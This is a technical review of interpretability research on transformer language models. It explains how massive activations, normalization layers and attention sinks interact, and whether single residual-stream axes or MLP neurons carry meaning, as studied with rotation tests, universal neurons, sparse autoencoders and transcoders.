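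The effect of deleting an outlier coordinate also depends on where researchers delete it. If a coordinate matters only because it sets how much normalization rescales the others, deleting it after normalization should do little. This fits the results for GPT-2's final layer, where Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed coordinates through LayerNorm's gain and bias. But Dettmers and colleagues zeroed outliers in the vectors entering the attention matrices. In a pre-norm model these vectors have already been normalized, yet the largest attention probability fell from about 40% to 20%, so those outliers must have influenced attention directly.

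A better test would fix the coordinate at its average value instead of zero. This keeps most of the rescaling but removes any differences in the coordinate between tokens. If the model still works, the coordinate is mainly a hidden parameter. If the model fails, those differences matter, although they could still just control the scale of each token's activations rather than represent a feature a person could name.

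## How normalization links massive activations to attention sinks

Outlier dimensions are large on most tokens. Massive activations are usually larger still, but they appear on only a few tokens, typically the first one or a delimiter such as a full stop. The same tokens are often attention sinks, which receive much of the attention although they carry little information. In most current language models, normalization turns every token that has a massive activation into nearly the same vector, and an attention head can learn to attend to that vector, which makes those tokens sinks.

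Mingjie Sun and others described massive activations in 2024. They counted an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeded 100 and was at least 1,000 times the median in its layer, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026). Smaller models show the same pattern at lower values.

Attention sinks became widely known through StreamingLLM, a 2023 method by Xiao and others for running a model on text longer than its training context. The method keeps the model stable by keeping sink tokens in memory (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026, *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*). *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that in Llama and similar models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads.

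A common explanation starts from softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into attention weights:

$$a_{tj}=\frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{m\le t}e^{s_{tm}}}$$

Here $s_{tj}$ is the score between tokens $t$ and $j$, and $a_{tj}$ is the share of its attention that token $t$ gives to token $j$. The shares add up to 1, so a head can't give every token zero attention. If 100 ordinary tokens have a score of 0 and the first token has a score of 7, the first token gets about 92% of the attention. If the first token's value vector, which the head passes on, is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Chen and colleagues found unusually small value vectors at the sink tokens of their models.

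### How an MLP writes a spike

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. They count attention and MLP blocks separately, so Llama-2 7B has 64 blocks. In that model, the massive activations appear suddenly in the output of block 4, an MLP. They persist because later blocks only add to the residual stream, and the middle blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller at the same coordinates. Block 62 then adds values of about the same size as the massive activations but with the opposite sign, which cancels them shortly before the output head.

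These models use gated MLPs. For a normalized input vector $h$, the block computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(hW_{\text{gate}})\odot hW_{\text{up}}\big)W_{\text{out}},\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. SiLU is close to $z$ for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones. If it leaves its inputs almost unchanged, every output is a sum of products of two linear functions of $h$, so doubling $h$ quadruples the output. In Llama-2 7B, one direction $s$ dominates this sum for each coordinate $k$ that spikes:

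$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(h\cdot s)^2$$

The direction $s$ is nearly the same for all the spiking coordinates, and only the multiplier $\lambda_k$ differs. Suppose two of these coordinates have multipliers of 10 and −5. A token with $h\cdot s=2$ has values of 40 and −20 there, and a token with $h\cdot s=10$ has values of 1,000 and −500. The coordinates therefore spike together in a fixed ratio, and they hardly spike for tokens that don't align with $s$.

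Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked the assumption about SiLU in six models and found that it roughly holds in only one, Llama-2 7B. The cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output on spiking tokens was 0.97 in Llama-2 7B and 0.30 in QwQ-32B.

The growth is still quadratic without this assumption. Mao and colleagues prove that if one coordinate of $h$ takes a large value $x$ and the others stay fixed, the output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector. That vector is a weighted sum of the output weights of the neurons whose gate has the right sign. In Llama-3.2-1B, the large coordinate is number 894. In one example, its value was 8.8 for the first token, while every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. A single neuron, number 1417, supplies nearly all of the fixed vector. In the other five models, two or three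 neurons together usually do so.

To test coordinate 894, Mao and colleagues fed the MLP random vectors and swapped the largest entry into a chosen position. The output spiked when that position was 894 but not when it was 0 or 1742. In a rotated copy of the model, the trigger would be a direction spread over all the coordinates, but neuron 1417 would keep its role.

They conclude that this one coordinate controls the spike, but another of their experiments makes that doubtful. They overwrote coordinate 894 on the first token of ten sentences and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. The average share stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upwards, including zero, and dropped to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. Either the token's other coordinates can still trigger a spike, or a much smaller spike is enough for a sink. (The remaining 0.46 is less than it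 seems. In a ten-token sentence, perfectly even attention would already give the first token an average of 0.29, because early tokens have few others to attend to.)

### Why the first token spikes

In these models a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token always gives all its attention to itself. Its attention output is then a fixed linear function of its own vector. Sun and colleagues argue that this function steers the first token towards the trigger direction $s$, almost whatever the token is. When they put each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama-3 8B's vocabulary in first position, 127,956 of them spiked. Full stops and newlines are steered towards $s$ in a similar way, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

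Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested this by forcing the 16th token of a text to attend only to itself in every layer. They count a head as having a sink at a position if tokens from that position onwards give it more than 30% of their attention on average. In Llama-2 7B, the share of heads with a sink at the 16th token rose from 0.7% to 84%. In Qwen2-7B it rose from 0% to 51%, but in Mistral 7B only from 4% to 15%. Massive activations appeared at the same position. Changing the position information in the first token's key, by contrast, did little to weaken the sink there.

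Kiya and colleagues also fed models a single token repeated many times. Every token then averages over identical value vectors, so its attention output is the same as if it attended only to itself. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position, but attention stayed spread out, as expected, since no key can stand out when all the keys are alike. A spike therefore produces a sink only when most other tokens lack a spike. In Mistral 7B and Pythia-1b, the results depended more on the choice of token.

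### From a spike to a nearly constant key

Take two tokens with the vectors (100, 1, −1, 2) and (100, −2, 1, 1). RMSNorm turns them into roughly

$$(2.00,\ 0.02,\ -0.02,\ 0.04)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(2.00,\ -0.04,\ 0.02,\ 0.02)$$

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9993, although the cosine similarity of their last three entries alone is about −0.17. RMSNorm without a gain preserves direction, so the cosine similarity is the same before and after normalization, but the distance between the vectors shrinks from 3.74 to 0.07. If their first entries were 0 instead of 100, they would be 3.06 apart after normalization. A block that receives the spiked vectors therefore gets almost no information about which token it is processing.

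Sun and colleagues observed this collapse in Llama-2 7B. Before block 4, the vectors of different spiking tokens varied, and after it their cosine similarities were close to 1. Write $u$ for the direction of the spike, as a vector of length 1. The key of any such token is then approximately

$$k=N(x)\,W_k\approx\sqrt d\;u\,W_k$$

which does not depend on the text. A head has an attention sink when its queries consistently match this fixed key better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens. Other heads have queries that match ordinary keys just as well, and these heads spread their attention according to the content.

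The approximation holds for a spike along any direction $u$. The 4 × 4 Hadamard rotation turns the two vectors into (51, 48, 50, 51) and (50, 51, 48, 51). No entry stands out, but the cosine similarity is still 0.9993, and RMSNorm leaves the vectors about 0.07 apart. Only the sparsity of the normalized vector depends on the axes. When the spike lies on a few native axes, only a few rows of $W_k$ contribute to the key, whereas a rotated copy of the model computes the same key using all the rows.

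Sun and colleagues list sparsity and near-constancy as the two properties that make sinks possible, but in a trained model near-constancy is enough. A model could therefore have spiking tokens without any extreme coordinates. This might explain why Park and colleagues still found attention sinks in their model with Gaussian-looking activations. Comparing the length of the first token's vector with the lengths of the other tokens' vectors would test this, because rotations preserve length.

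*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) gives causal evidence for the link between massive activations and attention sinks in one model, Llama-3 8B. Setting the three most extreme coordinates to zero or to their layer's median throughout the network cut the share of attention going to the first token from 67.5% to 4.9%, while doing the same to three random coordinates had almost no effect. But the sinks survived the intervention in GPT-2 (54.7% before and 55.0% after) and in Pythia-410m (64.0% and 71.3%).

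Li attributes the difference to architecture, since Llama uses RMSNorm and the other two use LayerNorm. But LayerNorm's formula does not explain the difference. Subtracting the mean barely changes a vector of several hundred coordinates when one of them is huge, so LayerNorm also maps spiking tokens to nearly the same output. The models also differ in other ways, such as GPT-2's learned vector for each position, which could mark the first token without a spike. Li used only eight text sequences, and the intervention badly damaged all three models, so it removed more than the sinks.

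### Training with other normalization layers

If spikes matter because of how RMSNorm transforms them, changing the normalization should change the spikes. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens. The sink ratio in the table is the share of heads with an attention sink.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
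| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with QK-norm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich normalization also normalizes each block's output, so a single block can't add an arbitrarily large value. With 4,096 coordinates, no entry of an RMSNorm output can exceed 64 before the gain is applied. The largest activation fell by a factor of seven, but the sink ratio hardly changed. Spike size is also an unreliable measure of architectural privilege. The pre-norm model had much larger spikes, even though an ordinary pre-norm architecture doesn't privilege the native axes and the output gains of a sandwich model generally do.

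The QK-norm variant still normalizes each block's output, but on the input side it normalizes only the queries and keys. Its spikes were even smaller, which Sun and colleagues take as confirmation that spikes mainly serve to influence queries and keys.

With DynamicTanh, a large entry doesn't shrink the others. At $\alpha=1$, the two example vectors become (1, 0.76, −0.76, 0.96) and (1, −0.96, 0.76, 0.76), whose cosine similarity is 0.14. A spike therefore wouldn't make tokens alike, and the model trained with DynamicTanh had only small spikes. That model still had the highest sink ratio of the four, so its heads must identify the first token in some other way.

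Qiu and colleagues found that DynamicTanh performed worse than RMSNorm in a model with 2 billion parameters, although the perplexities suggest no loss in performance. Training with DynamicTanh diverged except at a low learning rate, where the final loss was 2.216, compared with 1.964 for RMSNorm. The learning rate could explain part of the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues trained their RMSNorm model with a rate of 0.0043, about nine times the highest rate at which DynamicTanh was stable. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 for their baseline and got no improvement from rates above 0.0006, so being limited to low rates would have put their DynamicTanh model at less of a disadvantage.

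In the 7-billion-parameter model, replacing the gated MLPs with single linear layers reduced the largest activation to 688, and replacing them with extra attention layers reduced it to 637. The spikes then built up over several layers instead of in one step, so gated MLPs amplify spikes efficiently but are not necessary for them. Sinks depended strongly on the size of the attention heads. When each head had 8 dimensions instead of 128, the sink ratio fell to 4.1%. Sun and colleagues explain that a small head has too little room to keep the sink's key apart from the ordinary keys.

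### Gated attention

Gated attention multiplies the output of attention by learned numbers. If these numbers depend on the token's current hidden vector, a head can switch itself off without sending its attention to a sink. Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of gate in the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
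| From the hidden vector, one per coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| From the hidden vector, one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| From the hidden vector, one per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Independent of the input, one per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| From the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Giving each head its own gate that depends on the hidden vector nearly eliminates both massive activations and attention sinks. A single gate per token scales all heads equally, so it can't switch off just one head, and many sinks remain. A gate that ignores the context helps much less. Sun and colleagues conclude that a sink is a learned substitute for a gate that depends on the context.

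The model with one gate per token also separates the two phenomena, since its spike shrank by more than 90% but about two thirds of the sinks remained.

### Massive activations as gradient regulators

RMSNorm removes the overall scale of its input, so a block could receive nearly the same vector whether a spike is 400 or 4,000. Chen and colleagues therefore look to the backward pass, which computes gradients, to explain why the spikes are so large. They argue that attention sinks create a problem during training and that massive activations relieve it.

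Attention weights carry gradients backwards as well as values forwards. If $g_t$ is the gradient at a head's output for token $t$, the gradient for the value vector of token $j$ is

$$\nabla_{v_j}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge j}a_{tj}\,g_t$$

Suppose 1,000 later tokens each give half their attention to the first one. The first token's value vector then receives 500 times the gradient of a single token if their gradients all point the same way, and about 16 times if the gradients are independent. Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink. Across Qwen, Llama and GLM models and several models they trained themselves, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

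The gradient then has to pass back through RMSNorm. Without a gain, RMSNorm turns a gradient $g_y$ at its output into

$$g_x=\frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\left(g_y-\frac{g_y\cdot x}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,x\right)$$

at its input. The second term removes the part of the gradient that points along $x$, and the factor in front makes the gradient smaller when $x$ is larger. In the example, a first entry of 100 instead of 0 raises the root mean square from 1.22 to 50.0, so the factor in front becomes about 41 times smaller. A massive activation thus shields the earlier layers from the gradient sink.

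To test this, Chen and colleagues weakened the gradient in another way. Their method, V-scale, replaces each value vector $v$ with

$$\hat v=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C}\,v$$

where $C$ is a learned positive number. This mostly affects sink tokens, because their value vectors are small. In a model with 300 million parameters, the typical ratio of the first token's gradient to that of other early tokens fell from 40.3 to 5.6. The attention sinks remained, but the massive activations became much smaller.

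V-scale also shrinks the values in the forward pass, so Chen and colleagues trained a control in which the forward pass used the original values and only the gradients changed. Massive activations shrank again, and many attention sinks remained. This result is the strongest evidence that gradients help determine how large massive activations grow, although the control covered only one small size.

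The factor $1/\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ depends on the length of the whole vector, so this account also does not require the spike to lie on a native axis. McClendon and colleagues deleted large coordinates of the sink token one at a time in a model with 51 million parameters. Deleting the largest changed the token's RMS by only about 5%, and the product of the gradient's size and the RMS stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 for all the deletions. As in BERT, the coordinates seem to depend on the random seed. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their seed had no overlap among their three largest sink coordinates.

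Weight decay also affects the size of the spikes. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak size of the largest activation was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak. In the 7-billion-parameter model of Sun and colleagues, turning weight decay off raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, but the sink ratio fell to 33.8% and perplexity rose slightly. The size of a spike therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many heads use it.

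### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Both accounts can be true because they describe different processes. In a trained model, a spike in an early layer can cause sinks in later layers, as the interventions in Llama models show. During training, sinks can cause spikes to grow. The disagreement is about why training produces such large values.

Most of the experiments fit either account. With DynamicTanh, a spike neither makes tokens alike nor reduces the gradients of other coordinates. In the QK-norm variant, the value vectors come from the unnormalized stream, so a spike there would not weaken the gradient that flows back through them. Gated attention removes both the attention sinks and the gradient sink. Massive activations also did not form when Mingjie Sun and others gave attention an explicit learned bias, which draws both attention and gradients away from real tokens.

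One result is harder to reconcile with the gradient account. Sun and colleagues trained a model whose loss covered only token positions from 1,024 to 4,096. The sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0% at the same perplexity, while the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 38,470. If spikes are a response to sinks, fewer sinks should have meant smaller spikes. The result is not decisive, because the sink ratio only counts heads above a threshold, and a few heads that collect attention from thousands of tokens could still create a strong gradient sink. Measuring the first token's gradient in this model would show whether they do.

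A more direct test would change only RMSNorm's backward pass, replacing the factor $1/\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ with a constant. Growing a spike would then no longer reduce the gradient but would still make the token's key nearly constant. If spikes still formed, gradient regulation could not be their main cause.

The opposite test would be to give the first token a fixed learned key in each head but still compute its value vector from the residual stream. The heads could then use the first token as a sink without a spike, while gradients would still collect there. Spikes should still grow if the gradient account is right, but not if the forward account is.

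### What a sink might be for

Neither account fully explains why heads attend to the first token at all. The simplest explanation is that heads need a way to leave the residual stream nearly unchanged, and the results for gated attention support this.

Barbero and others argued in 2025 that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which attention averages information across tokens so many times that their vectors can become too similar. Attention to an uninformative first token limits this averaging. Li's intervention is consistent with this idea. When Li removed the extreme coordinates from Llama-3 8B, the entropy of the attention weights rose from 1.37 to 3.84, roughly the difference between attending evenly to 4 tokens and attending evenly to 47. But the model's loss rose from 3.2 to 14.1, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from mixing.

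Sun and colleagues found that training on long contexts produced fewer sinks, whereas we might expect more if sinks mainly prevented over-mixing in long texts. They suggest that sinks let some heads concentrate on nearby words by giving the first token the attention that would otherwise go to distant words. This is most useful when the training loss includes predictions from short contexts.

A sink can also carry information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish sinks that do nothing from sinks that broadcast by adding the same nonzero vector to many tokens. Their attention maps look alike, but a do-nothing sink has a value vector close to zero, while a broadcasting sink has one of normal size. They found both kinds in DINOv2, an image transformer. Setting the value vector of a do-nothing sink to zero had little effect, while replacing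 it with an ordinary token's value vector disrupted the model. Gated attention removed the do-nothing sinks but increased the number of broadcasting ones. Image transformers let every patch attend to every other, so the proportions of the two kinds may differ in language models.

### Sinks in open models

Qiu and colleagues compared four open models in January 2026. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 had both attention sinks and massive activations. Two coordinates of Qwen3-235B's first token exceeded 1,000. Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, had weaker sinks, and its largest activation was 38.5.

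GPT-OSS keeps softmax but adds a learned term $e^b$ to the denominator:

$$a_{tj}=\frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{m\le t}e^{s_{tm}}}$$

The weights no longer have to add up to 1. With two tokens that both score 0 and $b=3$, each gets a weight of 0.045, so the head passes on very little. Qiu and colleagues found no attention sinks on the real tokens of GPT-OSS, which also lacks massive activations. But both GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next still have outlier dimensions, so removing sinks does not remove every outlier.

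Linear attention, which doesn't use softmax, also makes the extreme values smaller. In 2-billion-parameter models trained by Qiu and colleagues, the largest activation was 510 with linear attention and 6,000 with ordinary attention. Some newer models combine both kinds of attention layer. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that looking for the largest activations is a less reliable way to find the sink tokens in these models.

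## Tests of whether single axes carry meaning in language models

The largest coordinates of the residual stream seem mostly to support the model's computation, for example by rescaling other coordinates or marking a token as an attention sink, but the ordinary coordinates could still carry meaning. In November 2026, de Varda and colleagues tested this by rotating the activations of twelve language models, much as others had done with image networks. After a rotation, single axes matched other models, brain activity and linguistic features slightly less well. The evidence that single axes carry meaning is stronger for the neurons inside MLP blocks, whose axes the activation function privileges.

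### Matching axes one at a time

De Varda and colleagues ran sentences through twelve language models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters: four sizes of GPT-2, three of Mamba, two of Llama 3.2, and one each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Pythia. Mamba is a state-space model, which works without attention. For each model, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each sentence, giving a table $X$ with one row per sentence and one column per coordinate. A second table, $Y$, holds targets for the same sentences. These targets can be another model's coordinates, measurements of brain activity or linguistic labels.

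For each target column, they find the single coordinate in $X$ that correlates with it most strongly, positively or negatively, on a training set. They then measure the correlation of that pair on sentences held back for testing. The alignment score is the average over all $d_Y$ targets:

$$s=\frac1{d_Y}\sum_{j=1}^{d_Y}\rho\big(\pm X_{i(j)},\,Y_j\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation, $i(j)$ is the coordinate matched to target $j$, and the sign comes from the training set.

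They repeat this with partial rotations $XQ^\alpha$, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and averaging over ten random choices of $Q$. The score doesn't drop to zero even under a full rotation, because the rotated axes contain the same information and each target is matched with the best of several hundred axes.

Finally, De Varda and colleagues search for the rotation with the highest possible score. They call the native axes arbitrary if they score no better than random rotations, and fully canonical if they score as well as the best rotation. The native axes scored somewhere in between, which they call "partially canonical".

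### A small but consistent advantage

With 627 sentences, Pythia-160M's average alignment with other models was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a full rotation. The native axes scored higher in all twelve pairs. Two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed had the highest native score, 0.30. Rotation lowered their score about as much as it lowered the other pairs' scores, so the axes' advantage doesn't depend on a shared architecture.

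For the brain comparison, the targets were voxels, small cubes of tissue in the language regions of people who read the same sentences in an fMRI scanner. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 (17%) in the first experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 (27%) in the second. The correlation fell for all twelve models in both experiments. The correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even for the most reliable voxels, responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only 0.09 on average in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second.

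The linguistic targets ranged from word endings to ratings of emotion. The table shows how much higher the native axes scored than random rotations, and in how many models.

| Target | Native minus rotated | Models with a native advantage | Score of the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentence | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
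| Correct category (caterpillars are insects, not gems) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| How strongly a word relates to each sense | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional tone of a word | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

De Varda and colleagues also checked four depths for each of the eight targets. The native axes had the advantage in all 32 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in 28.

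### What the best rotation measures

The best rotation beat the native axes for every model and target, usually by a wide margin. The comparison is demanding because a rotation can place an axis along any direction. For a single label, the best rotation is therefore roughly a linear probe, a classifier trained to find the most informative direction. For the native axes to be fully canonical, one of them would have to predict grammaticality about as well as a direction chosen for that purpose.

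A single rotation fitted to all the linguistic tasks at once did about as well as a separate rotation for each. This is not very surprising, because the tasks need only 23 directions in total and each model has at least 768 coordinates. But it rules out the possibility that the best rotations scored well only because each could specialize in one task.

The gap is smaller for brain data. Over all language voxels, the first experiment gave 0.037 for random rotations, 0.044 for the native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. The second gave 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both, the native axes scored about a third of the way from random to best. Earlier work on image networks and sensory brain regions had found native axes much closer to the optimum.

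### Whether outliers or normalization could explain it

De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special marker. Those tokens had activations orders of magnitude larger than the others, which "inflated our results". Excluding them removes most massive activations but not outlier dimensions, which are also large on ordinary tokens.

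An outlier dimension can lower the score of the rotated axes even if the ordinary coordinates are arbitrary. Suppose 767 coordinates vary across sentences with a standard deviation of 1, and one varies with a standard deviation of 100. A random rotation spreads the large one over all the axes, so each new axis has a variance of about 14, only 1 of which comes from the ordinary coordinates. Correlations with anything those coordinates represent shrink to about a quarter of their former size. (An outlier that is the same for every sentence does no harm, because correlation ignores a constant.)

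Outlier dimensions in $X$ could have dominated the rotated axes and affected the results if De Varda and colleagues rotated $X$ before rescaling its columns to the same variance. They describe the rescaling first in their supplement, and if they followed that order, no coordinate could dominate. Repeating the analysis without the outlier dimensions would settle the question, but the study doesn't include such a test. Outliers among the targets are a less likely explanation, because about 16 of the 768 target coordinates would have to go from no correlation to a perfect one to raise the average by 0.021.

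The supplement describes another artefact, which may be related to LayerNorm. If the matching accepts only positive correlations, the native basis has only a marginal advantage in the second brain experiment. This happens because all the coordinates in GPT-2 XL's late layers share a component with the same sign. That component lies partly along the all-ones direction, which LayerNorm removes from the input to each block. GPT-2 XL was also the one model in which Gupta and colleagues found an unusually large all-ones component.

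The study doesn't isolate the effect of normalization. Its GPT-2 and Pythia models use LayerNorm and the others use RMSNorm, and the native axes had an advantage in both groups, so neither layer is necessary for it. But the groups differ in model size, training data and vocabulary, and Gemma 3 has output gains that can privilege the axes architecturally. A better comparison would apply the same test to models like those of Park and colleagues, which differ only in their optimizer and gains. If the advantage persisted in the model without outliers, semantic privilege would not depend on the statistical privilege that outliers create.

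### Sparse readouts and growth during training

De Varda and colleagues also trained linear regressions to predict the linguistic targets from all the coordinates together. They measured how concentrated each regression's weights were, using their kurtosis across coordinates. In every model, the weights were more concentrated on the native axes than on randomly rotated ones. They suggest that such sparse readouts reduce interference between features but didn't test this.

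It is also unclear whether the model itself benefits from carrying meaning on single axes. Researchers use the regressions to analyze the model, but the model's own weight matrices can pick out any direction in the residual stream as easily as an axis. A separate gain for each coordinate is one of the few parts of a pre-norm model that would make an axis more convenient to use than other directions.

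The advantage of the native axes develops mostly during training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 points in training, for five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the difference between native and rotated axes averaged 0.003, not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the end it averaged 0.014, and most of the growth came after about 60 billion tokens.

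Pythia has LayerNorm layers before training begins, so their presence alone doesn't give the axes meaning. Training could still do so through the LayerNorm gains or Adam. De Varda and colleagues suggest that axes could gain meaning from MLP neurons. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few of these neurons, it may respond to the same things they do, and similar MLP neurons can appear in different models.

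### Neurons that recur across training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured how many MLP neurons recur across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They ran 100 million tokens through each model and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four.

With thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after multiplying the other models' activations by a random matrix, which is roughly a rotation. For each of the four models, they subtracted the best correlation found this way from the best correlation with an actual neuron, then averaged the differences to get the neuron's excess correlation. A neuron whose best matches average 0.8 before the rotation and 0.25 after it has an excess correlation of 0.55.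 They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal, meaning that their activations correlated strongly enough with those of neurons in other models. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues took this as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour, though they acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. A neuron can also be meaningful without being universal. If one model has a neuron for plural nouns and another divides the same job between two neurons, neither of the two may correlate strongly enough with the first model's neuron to pass.

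The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Many fire on one particular word, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet have their own neuron. Others respond to plurals, medical writing, position in the text or a comma in the previous token. The universal neurons' inputs across tokens have heavy tails, as we would expect of neurons that respond to rare features, while other neurons' inputs look roughly Gaussian.

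*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. These neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers. Over 80% remained universal at later checkpoints. Removing universal neurons significantly increased the models' loss.

One universal neuron, neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, affects predictions by changing the standard deviation by which the final LayerNorm divides. It has large output weights but hardly changes any token's score directly, because it writes in a direction to which the output head gives almost no weight. Suppose two candidate words have scores of 4 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 98% and 2%. If the neuron doubles the standard deviation, the scores shrink to 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. When Gurnee and colleagues raised this neuron's activation,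 the predictions became less certain, but the ranking of the words stayed largely the same. The outlier dimensions in the residual stream appear to work similarly, but here a single neuron controls the effect.

### The case for directions

Recurring neurons are a small minority, as we would expect under superposition, where a model represents more features than it has axes. Rotating the axes can't give each feature its own axis, because the number of axes stays the same. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore concludes that researchers should look for a larger set of directions.

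Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do this by learning to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((x-b)W_{\text{enc}}+c\big),\qquad \hat x=fW_{\text{dec}}+b$$

Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Training makes $\hat x$ as close as possible to $x$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. The original version keeps $f$ sparse with a penalty on its total size. The penalty also shrinks the nonzero entries, so some newer versions instead keep only the $k$ largest entries.

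Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't depend on the native axes. If we rotate the activations and rotate $W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b$ to match, we get exactly the same features. SAEs have also produced many features that can't be seen in single neurons. When researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, a blinded human rater found the features much more interpretable than the neurons.

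Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and their choice affects the result. According to *SAEBench* (2025), larger dictionaries generally reconstruct activations better and have more interpretable features, but they can be worse at isolating a concept. Common summary scores for SAEs also don't always distinguish features the network learned from structure that an untrained network would also have.

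### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE features. A circuit is a small part of a network that can produce some behaviour by itself. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked the model's units by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average values. A good circuit preserves the model's preference for the correct verb when only the circuit is active, and removing the circuit destroys that preference.

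Earlier studies mostly used "neurons" to mean the coordinates of an MLP block's output. These are in the residual stream's basis, where no activation function acts. When Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons before the output matrix, their circuits were about 100 times smaller. This fits the idea that the activation function makes the neurons' axes meaningful, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the axes, because the output matrix also changes the number of coordinates.

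The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than those built from SAE features. A more accurate estimate of each unit's effect eliminated this difference, and about 200 neurons then reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. Results for two Gemma 2 models were similar.

In a second test, the model answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with a strong effect on this answer and selected 23 by hand, in groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state. The hand-picked groups are only a small part of the circuit, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for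 a person to interpret easily.

### Dictionary features that turn out to be neurons

Transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs, predict an MLP block's output from its input. Each transcoder feature therefore has an input direction and an output direction, as does each MLP neuron. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the features of 13 published transcoders with MLP neurons. They found many "neuron features", whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron (a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7).

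Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but fire often. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, they accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were much rarer in early layers.

Neuron features are also more reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same MLP with different random seeds. With a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 reappeared in the second run, including 7,600 neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 reappeared, including 10,500 neuron features. In one common training setup, many of the other features stayed close to their random starting directions, so they may reflect the transcoder more than the language model.

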